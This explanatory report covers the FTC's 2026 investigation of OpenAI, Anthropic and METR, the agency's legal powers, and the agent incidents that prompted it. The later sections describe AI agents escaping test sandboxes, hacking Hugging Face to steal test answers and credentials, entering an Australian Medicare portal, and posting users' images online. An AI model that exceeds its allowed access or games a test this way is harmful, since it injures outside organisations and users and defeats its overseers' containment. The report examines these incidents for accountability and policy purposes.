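# The FTC's 2026 investigation of frontier AI labs compared with its earlier actions on AI companies

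## How the FTC investigates and sues AI companies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US federal consumer protection and competition law. In the summer of 2026 it opened an investigation of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. That October, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported its demands to two of them. The FTC had already sent OpenAI a demand for information in 2023. It later studied companion chatbots and the partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies. It has also brought a series of cases over false claims about AI products. Comparing these actions requires some legal background, because the FTC used different powers for them and the amount of information made public depends on the power used.

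Congress created the FTC in 1914 with five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) describes the aim as expert judgement that would carry over from one administration to the next. The 1914 law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office", but President Trump gave no such reason when he fired the two Democratic commissioners in 2025. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the firing of one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, by six votes to three, according to *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (Michigan Public, 2026). In December Trump's nominee for an open seat was Chris Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection work and would be the third Republican on the commission, according to *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick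 faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026). Until the Senate confirms someone, two Republicans make the decisions that the law assigns to "the Commission".

No US statute gives the FTC a specific mandate over AI safety. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, as Branch notes, so the agency relies mainly on a general ban on unfair and deceptive business conduct that dates from 1938. Congress has added narrower duties that touch AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, for instance, requires online platforms to remove nonconsensual sexual images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a victim's request. That duty took effect on 19 May 2026, and the FTC (2026) told the Senate that it is responsible for enforcing it. But the law covers only this kind of content, not how a lab tests a model or contains an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers.

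The FTC can write rules that define particular practices as unfair or deceptive once it has reason to believe they are prevalent. It could use this power to write an AI rule, but it has shown no wish to. In January 2026, Mufarrige told a privacy conference that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among the agency's planned rules, according to National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026).

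### The two tests in Section 5

The general ban in Section 5 of the FTC Act makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" unlawful (govinfo, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). The section exempts banks, airlines, telephone companies and some other businesses that have their own regulators, but not AI developers. "Unfair" and "deceptive" are separate grounds, and the FTC can charge a company with either or both.

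The statute does not define deception. The FTC uses the definition in its own policy statement, which its overview of its enforcement powers repeats (FTC, 2025). A company deceives if it says, does or leaves out something that would probably mislead a reasonable consumer on a "material" point, meaning one that matters to the consumer's choice. For example, a company would be deceiving consumers if it advertised that its AI agent always asks before spending the user's money when its engineers knew that the agent sometimes does not. Because the test is the likely effect on a reasonable customer, the FTC need not prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that a particular customer lost money.

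In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on how this test applies to AI, which *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) summarises. Under the proposal, a chatbot's wrong answer is not by itself deception. A company may deceive users, however, if it misstates how often its system errs, or if it builds the system to pursue aims that users would not expect and does not tell them. Disclosure can cure the second problem, but only if it is clear and conspicuous and changes what users expect, which a line in the terms of service does not do.

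Congress did define unfairness, in an amendment of 1994 that is now subsection (n) of Section 5 (15 U.S.C. 45(n)). The FTC must show three things:

1. The practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers".
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

A hypothetical company might sell an AI agent that occasionally wipes a customer's hard drive, without warning customers or including a cheap safeguard that would have prevented the loss. The FTC could call this unfair without showing that the company made a false statement, so unfairness seems the more natural ground for a complaint about unsafe design. It is also harder to prove, because the FTC must present evidence of the injury and weigh it against the product's benefits, which are large for a popular general-purpose model. Under the same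 subsection, the FTC may treat established public policy as evidence but not as the primary basis for calling a practice unfair, so a widely shared belief that AI companies should be more careful would not be enough.

### From a resolution to a closing letter

An investigation can begin with a news report, a complaint from the public or a staff member's hunch. At that stage the FTC can only ask for information. To compel it, staff normally need the commissioners to vote for a resolution authorising compulsory demands on a stated subject, as National Law Review's *AI Enforcement Update* explains. The commissioners can pass a resolution for a single investigation, or an "omnibus" resolution that covers a whole category of future investigations, so staff don't need a new vote for each one.

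The FTC voted 3–0 on 21 November 2023 to adopt an omnibus resolution for AI. It covers products and services that use AI, or whose sellers say they were made with AI or can detect its use. The FTC's announcement described AI as including machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". That definition is broad enough to cover today's AI agents, though the announcement does not mention them. The risks the FTC listed were fraud, deception, invasion of privacy, other unfair practices and the concentration of key inputs in a few companies.

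The resolution runs for ten years, to November 2033, and appears to be still in force. The one obvious threat to it came in July 2025, when the Trump administration told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review the agency's work under President Biden. The passage DiResta quotes covers earlier investigations, final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, but not resolutions. The 2023 demand to OpenAI came months before the November vote, so it needed some other authority. This was possibly a September 2021 omnibus resolution on unfair or deceptive practices relating to algorithms, which JD Supra mentions.

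Once a resolution is in place, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand (CID), which can require the recipient to hand over documents or physical objects, give testimony, or write answers and reports. Journalists often call a CID a subpoena, as the CBS headline did, but the two are legally different. According to the FTC overview, the Bureau of Consumer Protection may use only CIDs when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices. A subpoena covers existing documents and what witnesses already know, whereas a CID can also require a company to write new explanations of how its product works.

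A company that objects to a CID can petition the full Commission, the same body that authorised it, to limit or quash it. If the company loses and still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to enforce the CID. The company risks punishment for contempt only if the judge orders it to comply and it defies that order. This gives the company and the FTC a reason to negotiate how much the company will produce and by when.

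A 6(b) order, issued under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, requires a company to file written reports or answers about its business, conduct and relations with other companies. Unlike a CID, it can be used for wide-ranging studies with no specific law enforcement aim, as the FTC did for AI partnerships and companion chatbots. As with a CID, the recipient can petition to quash it. A recipient that ignores the order faces a daily penalty, starting thirty days after the FTC gives notice of the default. Receiving a 6(b) order implies even less suspicion than receiving a CID, since the FTC may choose recipients because they are large or typical.

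If an investigation turns up enough, the commissioners can vote to issue a complaint, the document that sets out charges. Section 5 requires them to have "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law, and to think that a case would serve the public interest. They can then take the case down either of two roads:

- **The agency's own process.** An administrative law judge holds a trial and issues an initial decision, which either side may appeal to the commissioners. If the commissioners find a violation they order the company to cease and desist. The company can take that order to a federal court of appeals, where the FTC's findings of fact stand if evidence supports them.
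- **Federal court.** Under Section 13(b) of the Act the FTC can go straight to a district judge and ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct.

Many companies settle before any of this happens. In the FTC's own process, the settlement is a consent order. The company accepts stated restrictions and gives up its right to appeal, without admitting liability. The FTC takes public comments, usually for thirty days, and then decides whether to make the order final. A final order binds the company much as a court judgement would.

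Section 5 allows the FTC to reopen a final order, including a consent order, when facts or law have changed or when it thinks the public interest requires it. In December 2025 the agency used this power to set aside a 2024 consent order with Rytr, a company with an AI writing tool. As DiResta recounts, the FTC concluded that its complaint had not described a violation of Section 5 and that keeping the order would unduly burden AI innovation. An old consent order is therefore good evidence of what the commissioners thought was unlawful at the time, but weaker evidence of what their successors think.

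An investigation can also end without a case. Staff then sometimes send the company a closing letter to tell it that the FTC plans no further action for now. They normally add that closing the matter does not mean that no violation occurred, and that the FTC may return to it.

### What the public sees, and what a confirmed investigation means

Most of the early steps happen out of sight.

| Step | What the FTC has decided by then | Normally public? |
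|---|---|---|
| Resolution | A subject merits compulsory demands | The FTC announced the 2023 AI resolution; resolutions for single investigations usually stay private |
| CID | This company may have relevant information | No |
| Petition to quash a CID | Nothing new until the commissioners rule | Yes, apart from confidential parts |
| 6(b) order for a study | An industry merits study | Usually, with the names of recipients; the answers stay confidential unless the FTC publishes parts of them |
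| Complaint | It has reason to believe that the company broke the law | Yes |
| Consent order | It accepts the terms of a settlement | Yes |
| Closing letter | It plans no further action for now | Sometimes |

As the row on petitions shows, a company that fights a CID before the commissioners puts the dispute, and often the demand itself, on the public record. Outsiders rarely read a CID partly because companies can avoid this by negotiating quietly with the staff. When nothing is public, an outsider therefore cannot tell whether no CID exists or the company is complying with a long one.

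The FTC ordinarily keeps even the existence of an investigation secret. An FTC overview gives two main exceptions for cases that do not involve mergers. The agency's press office may confirm an investigation if the company has itself disclosed it in a press release or in a public filing with another government body, such as a securities filing. The commissioners can also authorise disclosure on their own initiative when they judge it to be in the public interest.

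Such confirmation is not a finding of wrongdoing. The FTC sends CIDs to learn facts, and the commissioners apply the "reason to believe" standard only when they consider a complaint. Even a complaint contains only allegations, and a consent order usually leaves them unproved because the company settles without admitting them. The commissioners or a court can find that a company broke Section 5 only at the end of a contested case, which few investigations reach.

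A confirmed investigation shows that the FTC considers a subject worth its staff's time. If the text of a demand becomes public, its questions show which legal theories the staff had in mind, but not which ones they still considered viable after reading the answers.

### Penalties and refunds

A company usually owes no fine for its first violation of Section 5. The section gives the FTC three ways to obtain a civil penalty, and each requires something to be in place before the violation.

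The FTC's most important way to obtain civil penalties is to enforce an existing order. A company that breaks a final FTC order, including a consent order, owes a penalty for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The statute sets the maximum at $10,000 per violation, but the FTC adjusts it for inflation, and by 2024 it had passed $50,000. A company also owes a penalty if it breaks an FTC rule against a particular unfair or deceptive practice and knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the rule forbade what it did. The FTC has no such rule for AI safety.

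The third way reaches companies that were never party to a case. Once the FTC has won a contested case before its own tribunal and has a final order against one company, it can seek penalties from any other company that does the same thing while actually knowing that the FTC has held it unlawful. The agency typically sends companies a copy or synopsis of its decision so that it can prove they knew. Congress excluded consent orders from this provision, and the recent AI marketing cases that DiResta reviews all led to settlements or proposed settlements. Those cases can warn other AI companies about what the FTC dislikes, but they do not expose those companies to these penalties.

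In April 2021, the Supreme Court made it harder for the FTC to get refunds for customers. For years the agency had sued directly in federal court under Section 13(b), seeking an injunction and repayment in the same case. According to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), it had won $1.27 billion this way from Scott Tucker, whose companies made payday loans on allegedly deceptive terms. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award. Justice Breyer wrote in the Court's opinion that Section 13(b) allows a "permanent injunction", which concerns future conduct, but gives courts no power to order repayment for past conduct. Section 19 allows such awards under certain conditions, and the Court thought it very unlikely that Congress had meant to let the FTC avoid those conditions by suing under 13(b). The Court added that Congress should decide whether consumers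 were left with too little protection.

Section 19 is therefore the FTC's main remaining route to refunds. If a company has broken an FTC rule, the agency can sue for refunds whether or not the company knew of the rule. If no rule was broken, the FTC must first complete its own administrative case and wait out any appeals. It must then prove in a district court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company may also agree to pay as part of a settlement, as some did in the AI marketing cases.

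Suppose the invented agent that spends money without asking has cost customers several million dollars, and the false advertisement is the only violation. The FTC could sue in federal court and get an injunction against the advertisement, but not a fine or refunds. If the company refused to repay customers, the FTC would have to win before its own tribunal and then in court to recover their money, which could take years. If the company instead signed a consent order and later ran the advertisement again, the FTC could seek a penalty for every violation from the first day.

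## The 2026 investigation, known from official confirmations and press reports

The FTC opened its investigation of frontier labs in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it to reporters on 30 September. On 14 October it sent civil investigative demands (CIDs) for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony. The text of the demands is not public, and what is known about them comes from FTC spokespeople, unnamed officials, a person described as "familiar" with the matter and a securities filing by Anthropic.

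These sources are not equally trustworthy. A spokesperson speaks for the FTC, which has to answer for a false statement. A senior official who speaks anonymously probably knows the facts first-hand, but can present them to suit the agency and doesn't have to stand by them. A person familiar with the matter might work at the FTC, at a company that received a demand or at a law firm, so readers can't tell what interest that person has. But the on-record statements are also the least detailed. They establish that the investigation exists, roughly when it began and who received some of the demands, but very little about what the FTC is looking for.

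### How the investigation became public

The New York Post reported the investigation first, citing administration officials. An FTC spokesperson confirmed it to CNBC and CBS News the same day, according to *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026). The spokesperson told CBS that the agency was looking at whether the companies had broken the FTC Act. The spokesperson declined to tell CNBC which companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic were involved.

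The FTC usually keeps its investigations secret, so its confirmation of this one is a little surprising. The press office could have confirmed it if OpenAI or Anthropic had already disclosed it, but the reports mention no such disclosure, and Anthropic's public securities filing came almost a month later. More likely, the commissioners authorised the confirmation, perhaps only because the Post already had the story.

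Outlets differ on what the spokesperson confirmed. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* describes an investigation into the potential risk that the companies' technology poses to consumers, while *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) describes one into the "potential safety risks" of their products. The outlets mostly paraphrased the spokesperson, so "safety" may be a reporter's word. The difference matters because risk to consumers could include a misleading advertisement or a broken privacy promise, neither of which has much to do with whether an AI agent is safe.

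In a story BNN Bloomberg published as *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Reuters called the investigation the first official US regulatory action "delving into rogue AI agents", meaning agents that do harmful things nobody asked them to do. This was Reuters' own description, and the outlets do not attribute anything like it to the spokesperson. A senior FTC official told Reuters that the investigation was industry-wide, that it concerned dangers to consumers, and that the agency would issue formal demands and compel executives to testify.

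ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) at first cited only "a source familiar with the investigations". According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a later version cited a senior FTC official and described the subject as alleged unfair or deceptive acts. If that is accurate, the FTC was considering both Section 5 grounds, unfairness and deception, and had not settled on one.

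Neither company responded to requests for comment from Axios or Reuters that day. Ruberry (2026) pointed out in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that their executives had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House the day before.

### When the investigation began

The FTC has said on the record only that it opened the investigation in the summer. A senior FTC official gave the New York Post further details that are hard to reconcile. The official said at the end of September that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had "initiated an investigation into the leading AI firms a few weeks ago", which suggests late August or early September. But according to Constantin, the same official also said that Ferguson had opened the investigation before the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI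 disclosed that breach on 21 July, ten weeks before the Post's story. Walker also dated the start of the investigation to before OpenAI's disclosure.

The official who spoke to Reuters made a more modest claim, saying that Ferguson had concerns about the companies before the hack and that the hack made the issue more urgent. The accounts would be consistent if Ferguson took an interest in the labs early in the summer and opened a formal investigation some weeks after the breach. The phrase "a few weeks" may also have been imprecise.

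The Hugging Face incident also has no single date. Reuters later reported that OpenAI's agents had probed the platform in May, according to Constantin. If the official meant that probing, the investigation would have begun before May, which would contradict the spokesperson's statement that it began in the summer. The official therefore probably meant the main attack or OpenAI's disclosure.

When the investigation began helps show whether the FTC has turned its attention to the safety of AI agents. If it began before 21 July, the public disclosure of the breach cannot have prompted it. The FTC might have learned of the breach privately, or might have started from another concern, such as marketing or privacy. If it began in late August, the breach is the obvious trigger. The spokesperson placed the start in "summer", which is consistent with either date.

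The commissioners may not have voted separately on these demands, because the FTC's omnibus AI resolution of November 2023 seems broad enough to cover them. The reports do not identify the resolution the FTC relied on.

### What the FTC asked the two companies to hand over

The FTC sent the first known CIDs on Wednesday 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) broke the news the next morning. An FTC spokesperson then confirmed to CBS News that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for information about possible consumer protection violations, but declined to say more. The FTC has therefore confirmed the recipients and the general subject, but not the contents, which Curi learned from one person familiar with the matter.

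According to this person, each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents and the company's safeguards. The FTC also asked for marketing materials and documents detailing the company's privacy policies.

Anthropic has since described the demand in its S-1, the registration document that a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reported what the filing disclosed. The filing is better evidence than an anonymous source, because Anthropic has read the demand and investors can sue over a misleading account of it.

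| Subject | The person familiar, as reported by Curi | Anthropic's filing, as reported by Almazora |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Documents about security incidents | Security, with no separate mention of incidents |
| Safeguards | Documents about safeguarding practices | Product safety and security |
| Marketing | Marketing materials | No separate mention; may fall under consumer protection |
| Privacy | Documents detailing privacy policies | Privacy and data protection |

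The two accounts match well, since both include privacy and some form of safety or security. Only Curi's source mentions the request for marketing materials, although it would be strange for the FTC to investigate possible deception without asking what the company had told its customers.

These categories would let the staff pursue either ground of Section 5. For deception, they could compare a company's public claims about its safeguards with its internal records of what went wrong, and look for claims that its own engineers had reason to doubt. For unfairness, they could use the same incident records to determine who was injured, whether those people were consumers, and whether a cheap precaution would have prevented the injury. The privacy documents could support a more traditional case, in which a company handles customers' data differently from how it promised. This is an inference about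 how an investigator could use such documents, and does not come from the FTC.

The request for incident records is the best evidence so far that the safety of AI agents is part of the investigation. Public concern about the labs' security that autumn was mostly about agents that had escaped from tests. But "security incident" is also the ordinary term for a data breach or a stolen password, and the FTC has investigated those at many kinds of company. Without the text of the demand, outsiders cannot tell whether FTC staff defined the term to cover an agent's unauthorised actions, or how much of the demand concerns such actions.

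The length is not very informative either, because much of a typical CID consists of definitions and instructions, such as how to search for electronic files and how to identify documents the company withholds as legally privileged. A 50-page CID with a few dozen questions would be fairly unremarkable for a large technology company.

The FTC's theory may be written in the demands. By statute, a CID must state the nature of the conduct under investigation and the law that applies to it. The agency can phrase this broadly, but even a broad statement would probably show whether it had agents in mind. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a copy and could publish it, but neither appears to have done so.

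On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Curi reported both events in the same story, but the FTC has only asked for information, while the states have made specific allegations that OpenAI must answer in court.

### The demands for testimony

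Curi's source had said in mid-October that the FTC planned to make top AI executives testify about their products. On Monday 26 October, twelve days after the document demands, a spokesperson told Axios that the FTC had sent demands for testimony to Anthropic executives that day (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had also received demands, but gave no further detail.

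These facts are all on the record, so they are firmer than the contents of the CIDs, but they don't establish who else must testify. OpenAI is the natural guess, because it was the only company besides Anthropic that had received a document demand by then. However, in a reporter's paraphrase, the spokesperson referred to other *companies*, in the plural. Taken literally, this means that the FTC had contacted people at one or more labs that it has never named in connection with the investigation. It would also be the first sign that the "industry-wide" investigation that the official described to Reuters had gone beyond the two best-known targets. But one plural noun in a paraphrase is weak evidence for either conclusion.

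Testimony can give the FTC information missing from documents. An incident report might record when an agent got out of a test environment, but not whether the chief executive had heard about it before telling customers that the product was secure. Staff can ask the executive under oath. The FTC can prove deception without the answer, but may need it to win refunds under Section 19, which depend partly on what a reasonable person in the executive's place would have known.

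Investigators usually prefer to read the documents before questioning a witness. Twelve days is much too short for a company to produce everything in a 50-page demand, let alone for FTC staff to read it. The FTC may be in a hurry, or it may have wanted to reserve dates for later in the year. Curi's story gives no dates for the testimony.

The demands arrived on the day Anthropic was pitching investors on its share offering. Curi connected them with the warning in the company's filing that it would probably continue to receive disproportionate government scrutiny. The spokesperson's statement only weakly supports that connection, because executives at OpenAI or elsewhere may have received the same demands that day without the FTC naming their employers.

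No later step in the investigation seems to have become public by early December 2026. There are no reports of new named recipients, completed testimony or a complaint. There is also no sign of a petition to quash, and this absence is more informative because the FTC normally publishes such petitions. A recipient has at most 20 days after service to file one unless the staff extend the deadline, so the standard period for the October document demands ended in early November. Most likely, both companies are complying or negotiating over how much to produce. But the staff can extend the deadline during such talks, so a company could still challenge the demands.

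### METR's place in the investigation

The senior official who spoke to Reuters on 30 September named METR, OpenAI and Anthropic among the planned recipients of demands for information and testimony. METR's inclusion was unexpected because METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests other organisations' AI models and does not sell one of its own. CBS News also reported that the FTC planned to request information from METR, according to Constantin.

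The reports differ on METR's role in the investigation. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) presented METR as a target, saying that the FTC was investigating the top American labs and "a prominent safety watchdog" over the potential dangers of their technology. Reuters listed METR under "top AI developers", and Constantin's article counted it among the labs that the investigation covers. These last two descriptions are wrong about what METR does, so it is hard to put much weight on how any of these stories classified it.

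METR says its purpose is to find out whether the developers of the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. For most of its history it has measured what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. More recently it has looked for ways to assess whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. It works with AI developers to apply these methods, including when investigating incidents.

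This work has given METR an unusual view of several companies at once. The participants in its pilot programme of risk assessments were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, according to Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised METR on the programme. METR had technical access to each company's models and reviewed non-public information on the models' capabilities, their alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and the measures for controlling them. It then prepared a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages about all four.

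FTC lawyers would want to read the private reports. Suppose METR had warned a company that its monitoring missed certain actions by agents, and the company had then advertised the monitoring as reliable. The report would help the FTC show that the claim was misleading and that the company had reason to know it. The FTC could ask the company for its copy, but a copy from METR would let staff check whether the company had handed over everything. This is an inference from METR's work, and no official has publicly given it as the reason for including METR.

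The law also makes METR more plausible as a witness than as a defendant. A CID does not imply suspicion, and the FTC can demand information from organisations it cannot sue. The FTC Act covers corporations that carry on business for their own profit or that of their members, so the FTC cannot sue many genuine charities under Section 5. METR has no obvious consumers it could have deceived or injured.

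In mid-October, the person familiar with the matter also told Curi that demands would go to "third party AI organizations" later. The phrase fits METR well and suggests that the FTC distinguishes outside groups from the labs, though the source did not name any organisation. The timing suggests that METR had not received a demand by then, and no later report shows that it has.

METR looks much more like a source of evidence than a suspect. The main reason for doubt is that Ferguson has accused AI firms of stoking fear to win rules that keep out smaller competitors. An official with that suspicion might want to examine how independent METR is of the labs whose risks it assesses. But the officials in these reports did not describe any wrongdoing by METR, and METR does not appear to have responded publicly.

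### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how the company designs its models, according to Curi. OpenAI has made no comparable public filing, so this is the only known assessment by a recipient of how the investigation might affect its business.

The warning in Anthropic's filing implies that its lawyers thought a forced change to its models was possible, but not that they thought it likely. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of such a filing, so its lawyers have good reason to list anything that might go wrong. Anthropic's risk section ran to about 94 pages, according to a Reuters figure that Almazora cites.

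Even if the FTC never files a complaint, lawyers and engineers have to find and review the documents, and executives have to prepare to testify. A large fine is less likely than some of the coverage might suggest. According to Bot Mutiny, ABC News noted that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties, but a company usually owes none for a first violation of Section 5. Anthropic might still agree to pay as part of a settlement.

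Changes to model design would most likely come from a consent order or an injunction. An order might require Anthropic to make its agents ask for a person's approval before certain actions, or forbid it from releasing an agent that had failed a specified test. Such terms could easily cost more than a fine, because they would affect every later model while the order lasted.

Anthropic held off on pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its protections against theft. It warned investors that similar pauses could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead. The company chose that pause itself and did not attribute it to the FTC, but a government order that delayed a model for a month would presumably do similar damage.

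The filing also covered legal risks that do not depend on the FTC. Anthropic expected that it might be sued for negligence, product liability or failure to warn over harm allegedly caused by its models' outputs or autonomous agents. It told investors that the law has not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service, and that the answer could affect how much it owes. An FTC complaint would not decide such lawsuits, but the facts in it could help the plaintiffs. Some of those facts are already public, because Anthropic disclosed in the same filing that four of its models had broken out of their test environments and reached real computer systems.

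## The AI agent incidents behind the 2026 investigation

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images online. All four cases in the table came from testing, training or internal research, not from a product that a customer was using, which makes them an unusual subject for a consumer protection agency.

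| Incident | Who made it public, and when | Who was affected | What the agents took or exposed | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July | Hugging Face; holders of four accounts on other services | Internal datasets, credentials, answers to a test | Hugging Face and OpenAI |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic, 30 July | Three unnamed organisations | Credentials, access to a live database | Anthropic |
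| Medicare portal | Australia's prime minister, late September | An Australian government agency | Non-public files | The Australian government and OpenAI |
| ChatGPT images | OpenAI, 25 September | ChatGPT users | 53 images | OpenAI |

### The Hugging Face breach

Over a weekend in July, AI agents broke into part of the infrastructure behind Hugging Face's platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face published the first account of the attack, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets, but it was still checking whether they had reached partner or customer data. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and advised users to replace their access tokens as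 a precaution. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, though it did not know whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI also did not know at first who was behind the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, apparently to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI itself. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had found while investigating its own network. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the attackers were its own models.

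OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day. It had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards to do so. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI told them to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI set the task, weakened the safeguards and used an environment that failed to contain the models. OpenAI said the incident showed a need for stronger protections and monitoring during internal tests, and it deactivated the unreleased model.

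A week later OpenAI said the models had also got into four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face, and into a few more during other tests. They used two of the four accounts to support the attack and only read what was in the other two. OpenAI did not name the services. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had also corrected its own description of the attack, which had wrongly suggested that the agents hacked the cloud company Modal. The agents had used a system belonging to one of Modal's customers.

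On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the breach. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This is probably the most damaging fact about OpenAI's responsibility, because the company can't easily call the breach unforeseeable if it had warnings. The FTC also has an obvious reason to want METR's records, since METR worked on the analysis.

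Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Intent may matter to the police, but it would matter less to the FTC, which does not have to prove it under either Section 5 test.

### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. In the most serious case, the model extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, it put malicious software online for about an hour. Fifteen systems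 ran it, including one belonging to a security company whose credentials the model then stole and used. In the third case, a model broke into a company's web application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that runs some of its tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but also argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. That argument seems fair for the third incident but less so for the first, in which the model recognised that it was attacking a real system and continued.

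Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July, three days before it told the public. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, which might have remained unknown without Anthropic's review. Anthropic did not name any of the three organisations, so its account is hard to check. News reports such as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) relied on Anthropic's post.

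On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said that Anthropic was also analysing this case. Mythos 5 was one of the three models in the July disclosure. Anthropic's later securities filing mentioned four models, so the company had presumably found at least one more case by then.

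### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent broke into an online portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal.

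The harm seems to have been small. The portal contains non-sensitive statistics, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a similar assurance when he announced the breach, but qualified it with "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

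The delay in reporting the breach is harder to excuse. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent. The government was slow too, but OpenAI's four weeks account for more of the delay. The breach has since led to a government taskforce and strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

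### The ChatGPT images

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it had found 53 instances in which its agents posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, called this the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data. The links were unlisted, so strangers were unlikely to find them, but anyone who had a link could presumably open it. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had had most of the images taken down and was still trying to remove the rest.

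The images came from users who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train its models on their data. Few of them could have expected their pictures to end up on a public website as a result. Although 53 images is a tiny number for a product as popular as ChatGPT, this incident fits the FTC's usual work better than the Hugging Face breach does, because it affected consumers and OpenAI had made them promises about their data.

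By then OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations whose websites or services its agents might have affected. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that agents had also read US Census Bureau data and reposted data from the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said its review could take months.

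### The "tens of thousands" of incidents

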